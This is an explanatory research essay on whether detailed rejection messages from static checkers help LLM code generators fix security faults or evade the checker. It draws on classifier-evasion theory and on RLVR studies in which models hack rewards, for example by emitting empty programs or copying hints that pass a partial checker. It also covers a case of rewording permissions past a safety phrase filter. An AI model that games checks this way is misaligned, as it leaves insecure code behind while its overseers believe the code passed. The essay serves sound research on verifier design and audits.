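# Does telling a code generator why it was rejected teach it to evade the checker?

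## How a generate, check and revise loop works

Many programs written by large language models have security faults. A common remedy is to pair the model with an automatic checker, which tests each program against a set of rules. If a program fails, the model tries again. The checker may return only "rejected", or it may name the line and explain the fault. A fuller answer might help the model fix the fault. It might also reveal what triggers a rejection, so that the model's next program passes with the fault still in it.

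### One round

Suppose a model has to write a function that takes a customer's name from a web form and returns that customer's orders from a database. Its first candidate works, but it pastes the name directly into the text of the database query. A visitor who types a fragment of query language instead of a name can make the database run commands they choose. Programmers call this fault SQL injection.

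Before anyone runs the program, it goes through a static checker, which analyses code without running it. Here the checker reports one finding: a rule name, a line number and a short warning that untrusted input reaches a database query. The software around the model adds that finding to the next prompt, and the model writes a second candidate. This one might pass the name to the database separately from the query, so that the database cannot treat it as a command. The checker then analyses the new version. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the rounds continue until the checker reports nothing or the allowed attempts run out.

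A code-generating optimizer is a model and its surrounding software, which together repeatedly write code, receive a verdict and try again. These systems differ considerably in what they keep from one attempt to the next.

### What carries over between attempts

The simplest design revises within a conversation. The model itself does not change, and only the text in its prompt carries information from one attempt to the next. *Improving LLM-Assisted Secure Code Generation through Retrieval-Augmented-Generation and Multi-Tool Feedback* (2026) describes a typical case, in which messages from a compiler, a symbolic-execution tool and the static checker CodeQL are added to the end of the prompt for up to three attempts. In one method that Lunghi and colleagues tested, the prompt holds at most two findings, and each further one replaces the oldest. Information can also carry over between conversations.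 The three-attempt system saves its successful repairs in a database and shows the model similar ones when a new task arrives.

Evolutionary search keeps a population of programs instead of a single draft. Semmelrock, Strizzolo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve and Optimize by Evolving Code*, used it to produce solvers for industrial configuration and scheduling problems, over 50 to 100 iterations per run. A database stores every program with its score and with a text that names the failed test case, the type of failure and a suggested remedy. Programs with higher scores are more likely to serve as the starting point for the next attempt, and when the search picks a program again, its old error text goes back into the prompt with it. A message can thus lie unused for many rounds and then matter. (The verifier in this system checks the answers that the programs produce when run,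 so it is not a static checker, but the bookkeeping would be the same with one.)

When a model is trained on the checker's verdicts, what it learns is stored in its weights. In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave each program a quality reward *q* of 1 if their checker detected nothing and 0 otherwise, and a functionality reward *f* equal to the share of unit tests passed. The total reward was *αq* + (1 − *α*)*f*, where *α* sets the weight on quality, and code that did not run got −1. The formula does not use the checker's rule name, line or message. GRPO, a widely used training method, compares a group of attempts at the same task and credits each with its own reward minus the group's average. Every token of an attempt gets the same credit. If all the attempts fail with the same reward, the credit is zero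 and the model learns nothing from that group.

Training can also use the explanation in a rejection message. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), the model processes its failed attempt again with the error message included, which changes its predictions at some tokens. It is then trained to make those changed predictions without the message. This method reached 48.8% accuracy on programming-contest problems, against 41.2% for an improved GRPO. Those problems tested correctness, not security, but the method shows that the content of a rejection message can end up in the weights. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) explicitly aims for this, training the model to do well when no feedback is available. A bad habit learned in training carries over to every later task, while one picked up in a conversation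 ends with it.

### How a static checker reads code

The crudest rules list the calls a program may not use, such as Python's `eval`, which runs text as code, or the only calls it may use. Slightly more advanced rules match patterns in the program's syntax. The checker Bandit turns a Python program into a tree that represents its grammatical structure and runs its rules over the tree, while Semgrep uses rules that look much like the code they match. Both are quick, and both flag code that matches a pattern whether or not it does harm in that program.

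Data-flow tracking instead follows values through a program. In the detector that Yao and colleagues built, user inputs are "sources" and database calls are "sinks". The detector rewrites the program so that each variable receives a value only once, which makes values easy to trace. It then searches possible execution paths for one that leads from a source to a sink without passing a safeguard. In the example above, it would find the path from the web form to the query. CodeQL does this kind of analysis across functions. Data-flow tracking is slower than pattern matching, and it depends on someone having listed the right sources, sinks and safeguards.

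No such checker can be right about every program. In his 1951 dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behavior has a given non-trivial property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. For example, a perfect checker for the property "this program eventually writes to a file" could also determine whether any calculation finishes. If we add a line that writes a file to the end of a calculation that otherwise writes none, the combined program writes to a file exactly when the calculation finishes. Alan Turing had already proved that no program can determine this for every calculation, so the perfect checker can't exist.

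Rice's theorem is about what programs do, so it doesn't limit checks on their text. A checker can always determine whether a program's text contains the word `eval`, for example, but people care about the word only because of what the program might do with it. The theorem also concerns all programs at once, so a checker may still be able to decide what one particular program does.

A checker for a real safety property must therefore either err or give no answer on some programs. It can reject a program that lacks the fault, which is a false alarm, or accept one that has the fault, which is an accepted error. If it returns "undecided", the loop must still accept or reject the program. A designer can rule out accepted errors by rejecting every program the checker cannot clear, but this causes false alarms. A checker that accepts no faulty program is called sound.

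For the checkers in common use, neither error is rare. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, ran CodeQL on code that three recent models had written for a benchmark of 119 security-critical tasks. It missed 66.4% of the insecure cases and flagged 18.0% of the secure ones. Lunghi and colleagues measured Semgrep and Bandit together and got results that depend heavily on the tasks. On a benchmark built around weaknesses that mostly leave no pattern in the syntax, the two checkers flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure. On one whose tasks had been selected because checkers flag their solutions, they caught 80% to 94% of the insecure programs, but between 39% and 52% of the working programs they flagged were judged safe by a language model serving as referee. (That last range is a share of flagged programs,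 whereas the 18.0% for CodeQL is a share of secure ones, so the two are not comparable.)

### A search for control policies, and its 29 checks

In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar loop on a simulated steel mill. A hot slab passes through the rollers repeatedly, and before each pass a short Python program sets how much to squeeze it, how long to wait and how fast to roll. In each iteration, a language model, mostly Gemini 2.5 Pro, outlines three strategies in prose, picks one and writes the program. If the program crashes, the model gets up to three attempts to repair it. The program then runs on eight simulated jobs, and the model receives the total reward, the reward for each component, the final errors and the number of forbidden actions. The study included 52 runs, with 730 iterations in total.

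In most runs, the software replaced older messages with a summary once the conversation grew too long. The search then rediscovered the same small improvements several times within a run.

Siboni and colleagues also wrote an audit, whose first layer consists of 29 static checks in eight categories.

| Category | Checks | What they catch |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 4 | wrong function signature, missing returns, global state, class definitions |
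| Security | 6 | imports, `exec` or `eval`, file access, access to Python's internals, forbidden modules |
| List of allowed actions | 3 | list not consulted, or no fallback |
| Output bounds | 3 | settings outside the permitted ranges |
| Division | 2 | divisions that could fail |
| Use of inputs | 4 | key measurements ignored |
| Return paths | 3 | dead paths, results of the wrong length, no fallback |
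| Control logic | 4 | slab thickness ignored, constant outputs |

Further layers work out the range of values each output can take, try to prove safety rules with a theorem prover, and run the program on 207 test inputs. The audit takes a median of 0.05 seconds per program, fast enough to reject candidates during the search. Siboni and colleagues propose using it that way, but they ran it only afterwards, on 174 finished programs. The model received detailed messages from the simulator but none from the static checks, so the experiment does not show how a model responds to findings from static checks.

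The study does show the checker's errors in detail. The audit found no serious violation in any of the 174 programs, and the prover established three safety rules for every one of them. But for 55% of the programs, the range analysis could not confirm that the squeeze stayed within bounds. Rice's theorem makes inconclusive results of this kind unavoidable in general. One security check raised warnings about helper functions because it did not recognise their names. More seriously, an early version of the prover kept out-of-date values for code it could not translate. As a result, it gave unsound proofs for 63 programs that a thicker slab always gets at least as large a squeeze. One of these was the best program in the study, which breaks that rule. Siboni and colleagues found the defect only because they ran the audit on the whole collection.

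That same program satisfies every safety rule and can still fail at its job. When asked to roll a 100 mm slab down to 2 mm, it reaches 5.400015 mm and then keeps requesting passes too small for the simulator to carry out. I would not count this as an accepted error, since the audit had no rule requiring progress, but the practical result is much the same because a program that nobody should deploy still passes the audit.

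### Sending the reason back

*Enmo Safety* (Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves the rules and safety prompt surrounding a chat model, so it generates edits to those texts rather than programs. One model proposes an edit, and a fixed check refuses it if it contains a search pattern longer than 160 characters, a passage longer than 500 characters, or a phrase that weakens safety outright, such as "always comply". The system returns a refused proposal to the model with the reason, for up to three attempts. In the first seven rounds, the check refused five proposals, one for an overlong pattern and four for safety-weakening phrases.

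The two reasons invite different responses. When a pattern is too long, the model only has to shorten it, because the rule only limits length. When a clause contains a forbidden phrase, the model can propose something that does not weaken safety or reword the same permission, and a phrase list can't distinguish between these. The two edits that survived both the check and a later trial on held-out prompts were clauses against needless refusals, and Khan and colleagues concluded that such clauses act as permissions. On a second model, harmful requests succeeded 10.7% of the time with the evolved rules and 1.3% with none, although the overall difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant.

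### Repair, silence or break

A revision can make a finding go away in three ways. It can repair the fault, so that the program works and is secure. It can silence the finding, so that the program works but is still insecure. Or it can break the program. In the database example, a broken revision might drop the query altogether, which removes the risk of SQL injection but leaves the function unable to do its job.

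Lunghi and colleagues measure this by comparing each revised program with the one the same model wrote without feedback. They use a separate security test to label the outcome "solved", "silenced" or "broke". Two more labels cover findings where the feedback changed nothing important and programs that were broken to begin with. Evasion means a revision that wins acceptance while the fault itself remains, whether or not anything intended it. The "silenced" count is an upper bound on evasion because the separate test judges the whole program. If a model properly repairs one fault but an unrelated one remains, the repaired finding still counts as silenced.

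Breaking the program can be the easiest way to pass the check. When Yao and colleagues first trained a model for code quality alone, it learned to produce empty programs or nothing but comments. In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) penalized large changes in length because empty code would always count as safe.

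Repaired, silenced and broken programs all pass the checker, so a rising pass rate cannot show whether explanations help. An experiment also needs an independent oracle, a separate measure of whether the code is safe that is never used as feedback. The experiment can then keep the task, model, checker and number of attempts the same, change only how much detail the rejection message contains, and measure whether the balance among the three outcomes shifts, and in which direction. Raw counts matter as well as shares, because a more detailed message may simply cause more revisions, and so produce both more repairs and more silenced findings.

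The answer may also depend on the optimizer's goal. An optimizer rewarded only for acceptance gets the same reward whether it repairs the fault or just silences the finding. Which it does should depend on which is easier to reach from the current program, so a message that makes the repair obvious could help a lot. An adversary, such as the author of a malicious program facing a malware detector, needs the forbidden behaviour to survive, so any detail in the message is useful only for getting that behaviour past the checker. Most code generators are of the first kind, which is a reason for caution in applying results from malware to them.

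## What a label, a score and a reason each reveal about a checker

How much an optimizer can learn from a rejection depends first on what the reply contains. In the database example, the reply could take any of these forms, from least to most detailed.

| Reply | In the database example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | "rejected" | the program as a whole fails |
| Score | a risk of 0.83 | how close the program is to passing |
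| Rule name | "SQL injection" | which fault the checker tests for |
| Line | line 14 | where to look in this program |
| Message | "untrusted input reaches a database query" | how the code triggered the rule |
| Suggested fix | "pass the name separately from the query" | a version the checker will probably accept |

An optimizer with label-only access sees only whether each attempt was accepted or rejected, while score access adds a number. A silent rejection has no message, or the same one every time. An explanatory rejection includes information about what was wrong with that particular attempt, such as the name of the rule it broke or the line at fault.

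These kinds of feedback can be ranked only roughly by how much they reveal. A score and a rule name each give information the other lacks, and many static checkers produce no score. A suggested fix is also different in kind, because it points towards accepted code instead of describing what triggers a rejection. A good fix removes the fault, so even though it is the fullest reply, it may be less useful for evasion than a line number alone.

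A reply that can take *k* forms carries at most log₂ *k* bits of information. A label therefore carries at most one bit, the name of one of the 29 checks in the steel-mill audit just under five, and a line number in a 200-line program just under eight. The actual amount can be far lower. If a checker rejects 99 of every 100 attempts, a label carries only about 0.08 bits on average, because the optimizer could nearly always have guessed it.

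### One culprit among 64 items

Suppose a box holds 64 items, and an inspector rejects any box that contains one particular item. Each item is equally likely to be the forbidden one. To find it, a solver can resubmit the box with any selection of the items. If the inspector answers only yes or no, the solver can halve the remaining candidates with each test and find the item in six tests. No strategy can guarantee fewer, since five yes-or-no answers have only 32 possible patterns. If the inspector names the item, one reply is enough.

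Halving works only because the solver can test many items at once. A lock with six two-way switches also has 64 possible settings, but each try tests just one of them. With yes-or-no answers, the solver may have to go through 63 wrong settings. Seven tries are always enough if the lock also shows either how many switches are right or which switch is the first wrong one. With labels alone, finding one of 64 possibilities can therefore take six questions or as many as 63, depending on what the solver can ask.

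### Labels and counterexamples

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) studies how many questions a learner needs to identify an unknown set exactly. In a membership query, which is label-only access, the learner submits one element and finds out whether it belongs to the set. In an equivalence query, the learner submits a guess at the whole set, and the reply to a wrong guess includes a counterexample, which is an element that belongs to only one of the two sets. The paper also considers a restricted equivalence query, in which the reply to a wrong guess is just "no".

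Counterexamples can greatly reduce the number of queries a learner needs. Take rules of the form "reject if A and B are both present, or if C, D and E are all present", with any number of such combinations and no use of "not". Angluin proved that a learner can identify any such rule with *m* combinations over *n* features using at most *m* + 1 equivalence queries and *mn* membership queries, as long as it gets a counterexample for each wrong guess. Without counterexamples, some rules with 2*k* features and *k* + 1 combinations take at least 2ᵏ − 1 queries in the worst case. For 40 features and 21 combinations, the learner needs at most 862 queries with counterexamples and, in the worst case, at least 1,048,575 without them.

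If a learner expects a program to pass and the checker rejects it, the label alone shows that the learner's theory of the checker is wrong. Angluin's learner also has someone else to find the informative case, so a rejection message is not quite a counterexample in Angluin's sense. A line number gives similar help on a smaller scale, by saving the learner the search for the part of the program that matters.

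Counterexamples don't always help. Angluin also describes a family of *N* sets for which a learner needs *N* − 1 queries, even with six types of query and a counterexample after every wrong guess. This is because each reply either rules out only one set or is consistent with all of them. Similarly, a message that is equally consistent with every rule the checker might have adds nothing to a bare rejection.

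### Getting past a classifier without learning its rule

Someone can get past a checker without knowing its whole rule, by finding one accepted item close to what they wanted. In an oracle attack, the attacker cannot see inside a system but can send it inputs and observe the replies. Here "oracle" means the checker, not the independent oracle.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, analysed this problem for spam. Their spammer has an ideal message that the filter blocks, one message that it accepts, and a cost for every change to the ideal message. The spammer sees only labels. Lowd and Meek considered linear filters, which add up a weight for each feature and reject anything above a threshold. They proved two main results:

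- If features can take any numerical value, polynomially many queries are enough to find an accepted message whose cost is as close to the minimum as the spammer likes. (Polynomial here means that the count grows like a fixed power of the problem's size, not exponentially.)
- If each feature is simply present or absent, and every change costs the same, polynomially many queries are enough to get within a factor of two of the minimum.

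When each feature is either present or absent, deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. Evading the filter can therefore be easier than working out which features affect its verdict.

Lowd and Meek also tried this on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Their simulated spammer could change words from a list of either 1,000 or 23,000. The median number of queries ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the list, and the longest run took about 6.5 million. In every setup, the median number of words changed was within 17% of the minimum. But in 16.3% of runs against one filter and 27.6% against the other, the search could not start because it found no single change that altered the verdict.

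These counts are far beyond what most code-writing loops allow. Three attempts produce only eight possible patterns of labels, which can't reveal much about a checker with dozens of rules. But a single training run can easily include tens of thousands of verdicts.

Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended the theory to classifiers whose accepted or rejected region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Polynomially many labels are again enough if the attacker measures the total change to its input as a weighted sum of the individual changes. The attacker does not have to map the boundary, which would take exponentially many queries for convex regions in general. But they proved that no efficient method exists if the rejected region is convex and the attacker measures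 the change by straight-line distance.

Even a polynomial number of queries can be impractical. *Classifier Evasion*, a companion paper on open problems by Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, puts the best known method for a convex accepted region at around *D*⁵ queries for *D* features, ignoring logarithmic terms. For 1,000 features, that is on the order of 10¹⁵ queries.

The same companion paper shows that if a linear classifier returns its score as well as its verdict, *D* + 1 queries recover it completely. The *D* weights and the threshold make *D* + 1 unknowns, and every score supplies one equation. For a list of 1,000 words, 1,001 queries are enough to learn exactly how those words affect the score. Lowd and Meek's spammer needed a median of 9,000 to 25,000 labels on lists of that size to find one good message.

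These classifiers are all simple. When a filter's rules can combine "and", "or" and "not" freely, labels can be nearly useless. In Lowd and Meek's example, the filter accepts only two messages, and the spammer knows one but wants the other. The spammer can find it only by a lucky guess or an exponentially long search.

### What reasons add

*Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) gives the learner a short reason with each correction. The learner classifies an animal and names a similar one it has seen before. For example, it might classify a seahorse as a mammal because it resembles a horse. The teacher then gives the correct class, fish, and one feature that separates the two animals, "lives in water".

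Suppose the animals fall into *m* groups, each with a single label, and one feature is enough to separate any two groups with different labels. Dasgupta and colleagues proved that the learner then makes at most *m*² mistakes, however many features there are. In a demonstration with 101 animals, 21 features and seven classes, it made 14 mistakes before it classified every animal correctly. By contrast, earlier work had found that the general class of "or of ands" rules is computationally intractable to learn from labels alone.

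*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) gives the most extreme gap between learning from reasons and learning from labels. Its example is essentially the 64-item puzzle with infinitely many items. Each item is an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, and its label is the digit at one hidden position. The reason names that position. A learner that receives reasons makes only one mistake, while there is no limit on the number of mistakes a learner can make if it receives only labels.

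These results assume a teacher who is always right. Dasgupta and Sabato (2020), in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, allowed a limited number of errors and still obtained a bound that doesn't depend on the number of features. Bar Oz and colleagues then worked out the effect of errors more generally. If a learner makes at most *d* mistakes with a perfect teacher, *k* faulty replies raise the bound to (*k* + 1)*d* + *k*. For some problems, every learner can be forced into at least (*k* + 1)*d* − *k* − 2 mistakes. On those problems, with *d* = 10 and *k* = 5, the worst case rises from 10 mistakes to between 53 and 65. A misleading reason can therefore add about as many mistakes as starting again would. The effect is much smaller when the learner gets only labels, because the bound is then *k* plus terms of the order of √(*kd*) and *d*.

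Whether a checker's reason is faulty depends on what the optimizer is learning. When a checker rejects secure code, its reason accurately reflects the checker's rule but is misleading about security. The theorems therefore suggest that an optimizer given a flawed checker's reasons learns the checker's rule more efficiently than it learns security. This inference rests on results about idealised learners and would need an experiment to confirm it.

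*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) proposes a measure for feedback in ordinary language, called the transfer eluder dimension. It is small when one piece of feedback reveals a lot about the reward for actions the learner has not yet tried. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) uses this measure to argue that learning from critiques is no harder than learning from rewards. With yes-or-no rewards and a single right answer, the difficulty grows exponentially with the length of the answer. The guarantee depends heavily on the assumption that critiques are informative about the reward.

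### Where programs and language models break the assumptions

The theorems about evasion require a classifier that stays fixed and always gives the same reply to the same input. A static checker normally meets this requirement, but most of the theorems' other assumptions fit it badly.

In the evasion theorems, the attacker can submit any combination of features. Nelson and colleagues point out that real queries have to be legitimate objects, such as emails, and that constructing one with a chosen set of features is generally hard. This is probably harder still for programs, because a change to how data moves through a program tends to alter several features at once, and the changed program still has to run and do its job. There is also no reason to expect a data-flow rule to be linear or convex.

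Measuring an evasion by the size of the edit doesn't transfer well from spam to code either. A spam message with three altered words probably still sells the product. Altering one character in a program can completely change what it does, so the size of an edit is a poor guide to whether the function still works or still has the fault.

Language models also differ from the learners in the theorems, which remember every reply and discard every rule that a reply contradicts. Some code-writing loops, such as the steel-mill search, condense or drop older messages, so a model may need many more attempts than the theorems indicate.

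It may also need far fewer, because the bounds cover the worst case for a learner that starts with almost no idea of the rule. Bandit's rules are public, and a model may have seen them in training. A rule name would then reveal little new about the checker, although the line number would still help the model find the problem in this program.

The theorems are therefore a poor guide to how many attempts a model will need, but I think they are right that a reason usually saves attempts. A label also leaks information, so withholding reasons increases the number of attempts needed to learn the checker's rule but doesn't necessarily prevent a model from learning it. This matters most when attempts are scarce. It also slows an optimizer that is trying to repair the fault, because that optimizer loses the same information. A designer can instead limit the leak by allowing fewer attempts or by giving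 coarser replies, as the Ladder mechanism does for scores in machine-learning contests.

### Written feedback and the speed of optimization

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence of how much written feedback helps language models. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, improves the prompts of a system built from language models without changing their weights. In each round, it runs the current prompts on a few tasks and collects a score together with text from the evaluation, such as compiler errors or the criteria an answer failed. A language model uses this feedback to rewrite one of the prompts, and GEPA keeps the new version if it scores higher on those tasks. GEPA chooses the next version to work on from those that do best on at least one task, rather than always choosing the one with the best overall score.

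Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, which learns from the score alone, on six benchmarks using the model Qwen3 8B. A rollout is one run of the system on one task, including its evaluation.

| Method | Average score | Rollouts per benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 45.23 | none |
| GRPO | 48.91 | 24,000 |
| GEPA | 54.85 | 1,839 to 7,051 |

GEPA scored higher than GRPO on five of the six benchmarks, and GRPO scored higher on the mathematics contest AIME-2025, by 38 to 32. GEPA needed between 243 and 1,179 rollouts to match GRPO's best validation score. It used most of its rollouts to choose between candidates rather than to produce feedback to learn from.

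This is a large difference, but we can't attribute all of it to the text. GRPO changes the model's weights while GEPA edits prompts, and Agrawal and colleagues did not report a version of GEPA without the written feedback. The search strategy also matters. On four of the benchmarks, GEPA improved the average by 12.44 points, while a variant that received the same kind of feedback but always worked on the current best prompt improved it by only 6.05. In tests with GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA averaged 65.22. TextGrad, which also uses textual feedback, averaged 59.14, almost the same as the 58.67 for MIPROv2, which searches over instructions and examples by their scores.

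The self-distillation method of Hübotter and colleagues is a closer comparison, because both it and the improved GRPO it beat train the model's weights. Its lead of about eight percentage points is smaller than one might expect from GEPA's most striking figures, though the tasks and models also differ.

Agrawal and colleagues also ran early experiments on writing code for specialised chips. GPT-4o's code used only 4.25% of the chip's vector capacity on average, even after up to ten rounds of compiler errors and performance measurements. Access to technical manuals raised this to 16.33%. GEPA, whose feedback could include manual passages that matched the error, reached 30.52%. The baseline already had detailed error messages, so the model evidently also needed to know how to act on them.

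On the main benchmarks, Agrawal and colleagues measured performance on held-out tasks, with scores meant to reflect how well the system did them, so none of this is evasion. In a separate experiment, they instead rewarded GEPA for finding instructions that made a model fail. It found one that cut accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%, while leaving the task description and the required answer format in place. The same method can speed up progress towards a good goal or a bad one. If the goal is acceptance by a static checker, written feedback may well get a program accepted in fewer attempts, but the number of attempts doesn't show whether the fault is still there.

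## Why optimizing for acceptance can favour code that is accepted but wrong

A checker that returns only "accepted" or "rejected" can still push a code generator towards evasion. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out when this happens. RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) means training a model on the verdicts of an automatic check. Yao and colleagues trained their code model this way.

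### Higher reward, less correct code

Moya and colleagues divide responses into correct ones, accepted errors and rejected ones. They assume that the checker accepts every correct response. Let *p* be the share of all responses that the checker accepts, and *q* the share of accepted responses that are wrong. Correct responses make up *p*(1 − *q*) of the total, and accepted errors make up *pq*. The reward is *p*, regardless of *q*.

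Suppose training raises *p* from 0.40 to 0.60 while *q* rises from 0.10 to 0.45. The reward goes up by half, so a developer who watched only the pass rate would see an improvement. But the share of responses that are correct falls from 0.36 to 0.33, and the share that are accepted but wrong rises from 0.04 to 0.27.

Correctness can improve even when *q* rises. In this example, it would have improved if *q* had ended below 0.40. In general, correctness falls whenever *p* times the rate at which *q* is rising exceeds (1 − *q*) times the rate at which *p* is rising.

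### When the share of accepted errors grows

In this analysis, training continuously moves the model's weights in whichever direction raises acceptance fastest. Each group of responses also has its own direction, along which the logarithm of that group's probability rises fastest. Call these directions *c* for correct responses, *e* for accepted errors and *r* for rejected responses, each with a length equal to the rate of the rise. Moya and colleagues prove that *q* grows exactly when

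(*e* − *c*) · (*c* − *r*) + *q*‖*e* − *c*‖² > 0

They call the second term hack bias. Accepted errors earn the same reward as correct responses, so they influence each update in proportion to their share of what the checker accepts. Hack bias is never negative, and it increases with *q* if the directions stay the same, so accepted errors can reinforce themselves.

The first term, correctness-to-hack leakage, measures whether the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct responses. If correct programs tend to be shorter than rejected ones, and accepted errors are shorter still, a model that learns to write shorter programs will shift towards accepted errors even more than towards correct programs. If correct programs were the shortest, leakage would be negative and could outweigh the hack bias.

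The simplest case has one task and three possible responses, one from each group, each with its own adjustable weight. Here *q* grows only if the accepted but wrong response is already more likely than the correct one. Real models use the same weights for many programs, so *q* can start growing from a lower level.

Moya and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem with eight prompts and 48 possible responses to each. The checker initially accepted two thirds of responses. The table shows both terms at the start of training. Acceptance rose in all three cases.

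| Initial *q* | Hack bias | Leakage | Sum | Correctness during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | −1 | −0.6 | rose |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | −1 | 0.2 | rose, then fell |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | −1 | 1.0 | fell |

The rejected responses also affect whether correctness rises or falls. Moya and colleagues kept the starting value of *q* at 0.3 and changed only the features of the rejected responses. In one version, correctness began to fall almost immediately, and in another it rose throughout.

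The training signal here is one bit per attempt, accepted or rejected. Evasion can therefore grow even if the generator is never told why its code was rejected.

### Why the verdicts do not expose accepted errors

Moya and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to find the problem in the training logs if it uses only the checker's verdicts and what follows from them, even with access to every response, weight and gradient.

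Suppose a checker accepts two styles of database code, A and B. In the first case, A is secure and B allows SQL injection. In the second, the reverse is true, and in the third, both are secure. The checker accepts both styles in every case, so the rewards, updates and logs are identical. An alarm based on these records that correctly goes off in the first case would also go off in the third, where nothing is wrong. Even if the developer knows that some accepted code contains errors, they can't tell from the logs whether those errors are in A or B.

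The same argument rules out a guaranteed fix. A change to training that makes B rarer reduces faulty code in the first world, but it reduces secure code in the second. This also applies to the common penalty for moving too far from the original model, which limits how much the model changes but doesn't determine whether the change favours correct code.

Explanatory rejections probably don't remove this limit. A checker's findings depend on the program and the checker's rules, so they would also be the same in all three worlds. But the wording of a finding may help a model or developer work out what the rule is meant to prevent. That outside knowledge can rule out some of the worlds, and then the proof no longer applies. The theorem excludes a guarantee that covers every possibility, but a monitor may still work well on a particular task.

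### What audits add

An audit reveals whether an accepted response is correct. For code, this could be a separate security test or an expert's review. Adjusting the weights to make the errors found by audits less likely can also suppress correct responses, because correct and incorrect responses often share features.

Moya and colleagues' method, projected audit correction, therefore removes the part of the adjustment that would immediately change how fast acceptance grows. Every accepted response is either correct or an accepted error, so whatever the adjustment takes from the errors must go to the correct responses. Their guarantee requires audits that cover every accepted error the model might produce, and a correction strong enough to outweigh the effect of the reward.

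The experiment used Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. Each task gives six digits and a rule for replacing each digit with two others, so the answer has 12 digits. The checker tests only the last two. Each prompt contains a hint whose last two digits are right but whose remaining digits are wrong, so copying it gives a wrong answer that the checker accepts. The model first trained on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers the checker rejects. It then went through 20 rounds of reinforcement learning with GRPO, producing 320 responses in total.

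| Training | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| GRPO with projected correction, all accepted responses audited | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| GRPO with unprojected correction, all accepted responses audited | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| GRPO with unprojected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% |

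These figures come from separate test tasks, and those for reinforcement learning are averages over five runs. With GRPO alone, the model almost stopped giving correct answers while nearly all its responses passed. Auditing a quarter of accepted responses kept most of the benefit of full auditing, with an average of 72 audits per run instead of about 293. The projection didn't improve the final result, but it helped earlier. After five rounds with full auditing, correctness on a set of calibration tasks was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it.

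The experiment shows that a bare verdict can turn a shortcut into the model's usual behaviour. It gives little evidence of how often this happens in practice, because Moya and colleagues put the shortcut in every prompt and taught the model to use it. Audit results are no longer an independent oracle once they guide training, so a developer needs further tests to find out whether the code is safe.

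### Which blind spots training amplifies

A checker's error rate is a poor guide to the harm its errors cause. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that whether the model can learn to trigger the errors matters more. Random errors mostly slow learning down. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) flipped test results at random, with new flips each time a task came up. When the flips affected whole groups of attempts together, the best validation reward stayed within two points of the noise-free run at flip rates of up to 15%.

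A static checker gives the same program the same verdict every time, so its errors aren't random in this sense. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) shows how much that consistency can matter. In one arithmetic experiment, the checker wrongly accepted answers that contained a particular trigger word, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it, and training was only slightly delayed.

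But consistent errors don't always grow. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python tasks, one with the original tests, about three per task, and the other with about 105 per task. The weaker tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, yet the two versions finished only 0.20 points apart on held-out tasks. The weaker tests accepted wrong programs from the start, and the share of these didn't grow over 400 steps, or in a follow-up twice as long. Zhang examined the programs that had passed only the weaker tests and found that about 48% were genuinely wrong.

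Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, offer a possible explanation for these conflicting results. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, with a checker that accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer for each. They kept the number of wrong answers per problem fixed and varied how many problems shared the same one. Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had its own wrong answer, training cut this to 2.5%, and the model was right 97.4% of the time. When all 64 problems shared a wrong answer, the figure was 16.0% and accuracy fell to 84.0%. (The last result varied a lot, with between 2% and 56% of accepted answers wrong across ten runs. At a higher learning rate, the shared error grew in every run.)

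The effect arises because the model uses the same weights for all the problems. Each problem that accepts a particular wrong answer makes the model more likely to give that answer on other problems, and each problem that rejects it makes the model less likely to do so. When Li and colleagues gave every problem its own weights, the effect disappeared.

Zhang's weak tests differed from task to task, and the 55 wrong programs in the largest category of errors were all different, so there was no common shortcut to learn. A static checker applies the same rules to every program, so if its list of dangerous calls omits one, it will miss that call in every task that uses it. Such a gap is closer to the shared wrong answer, so the risk of amplification is probably higher than Zhang's result suggests. Whether errors are shared also affects which gaps a developer should close first. Li and colleagues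 compared two repairs that removed equally many errors from the checker, and the model's final accuracy differed by up to 38 percentage points. The better repair targeted mistakes that the model already repeated across problems.

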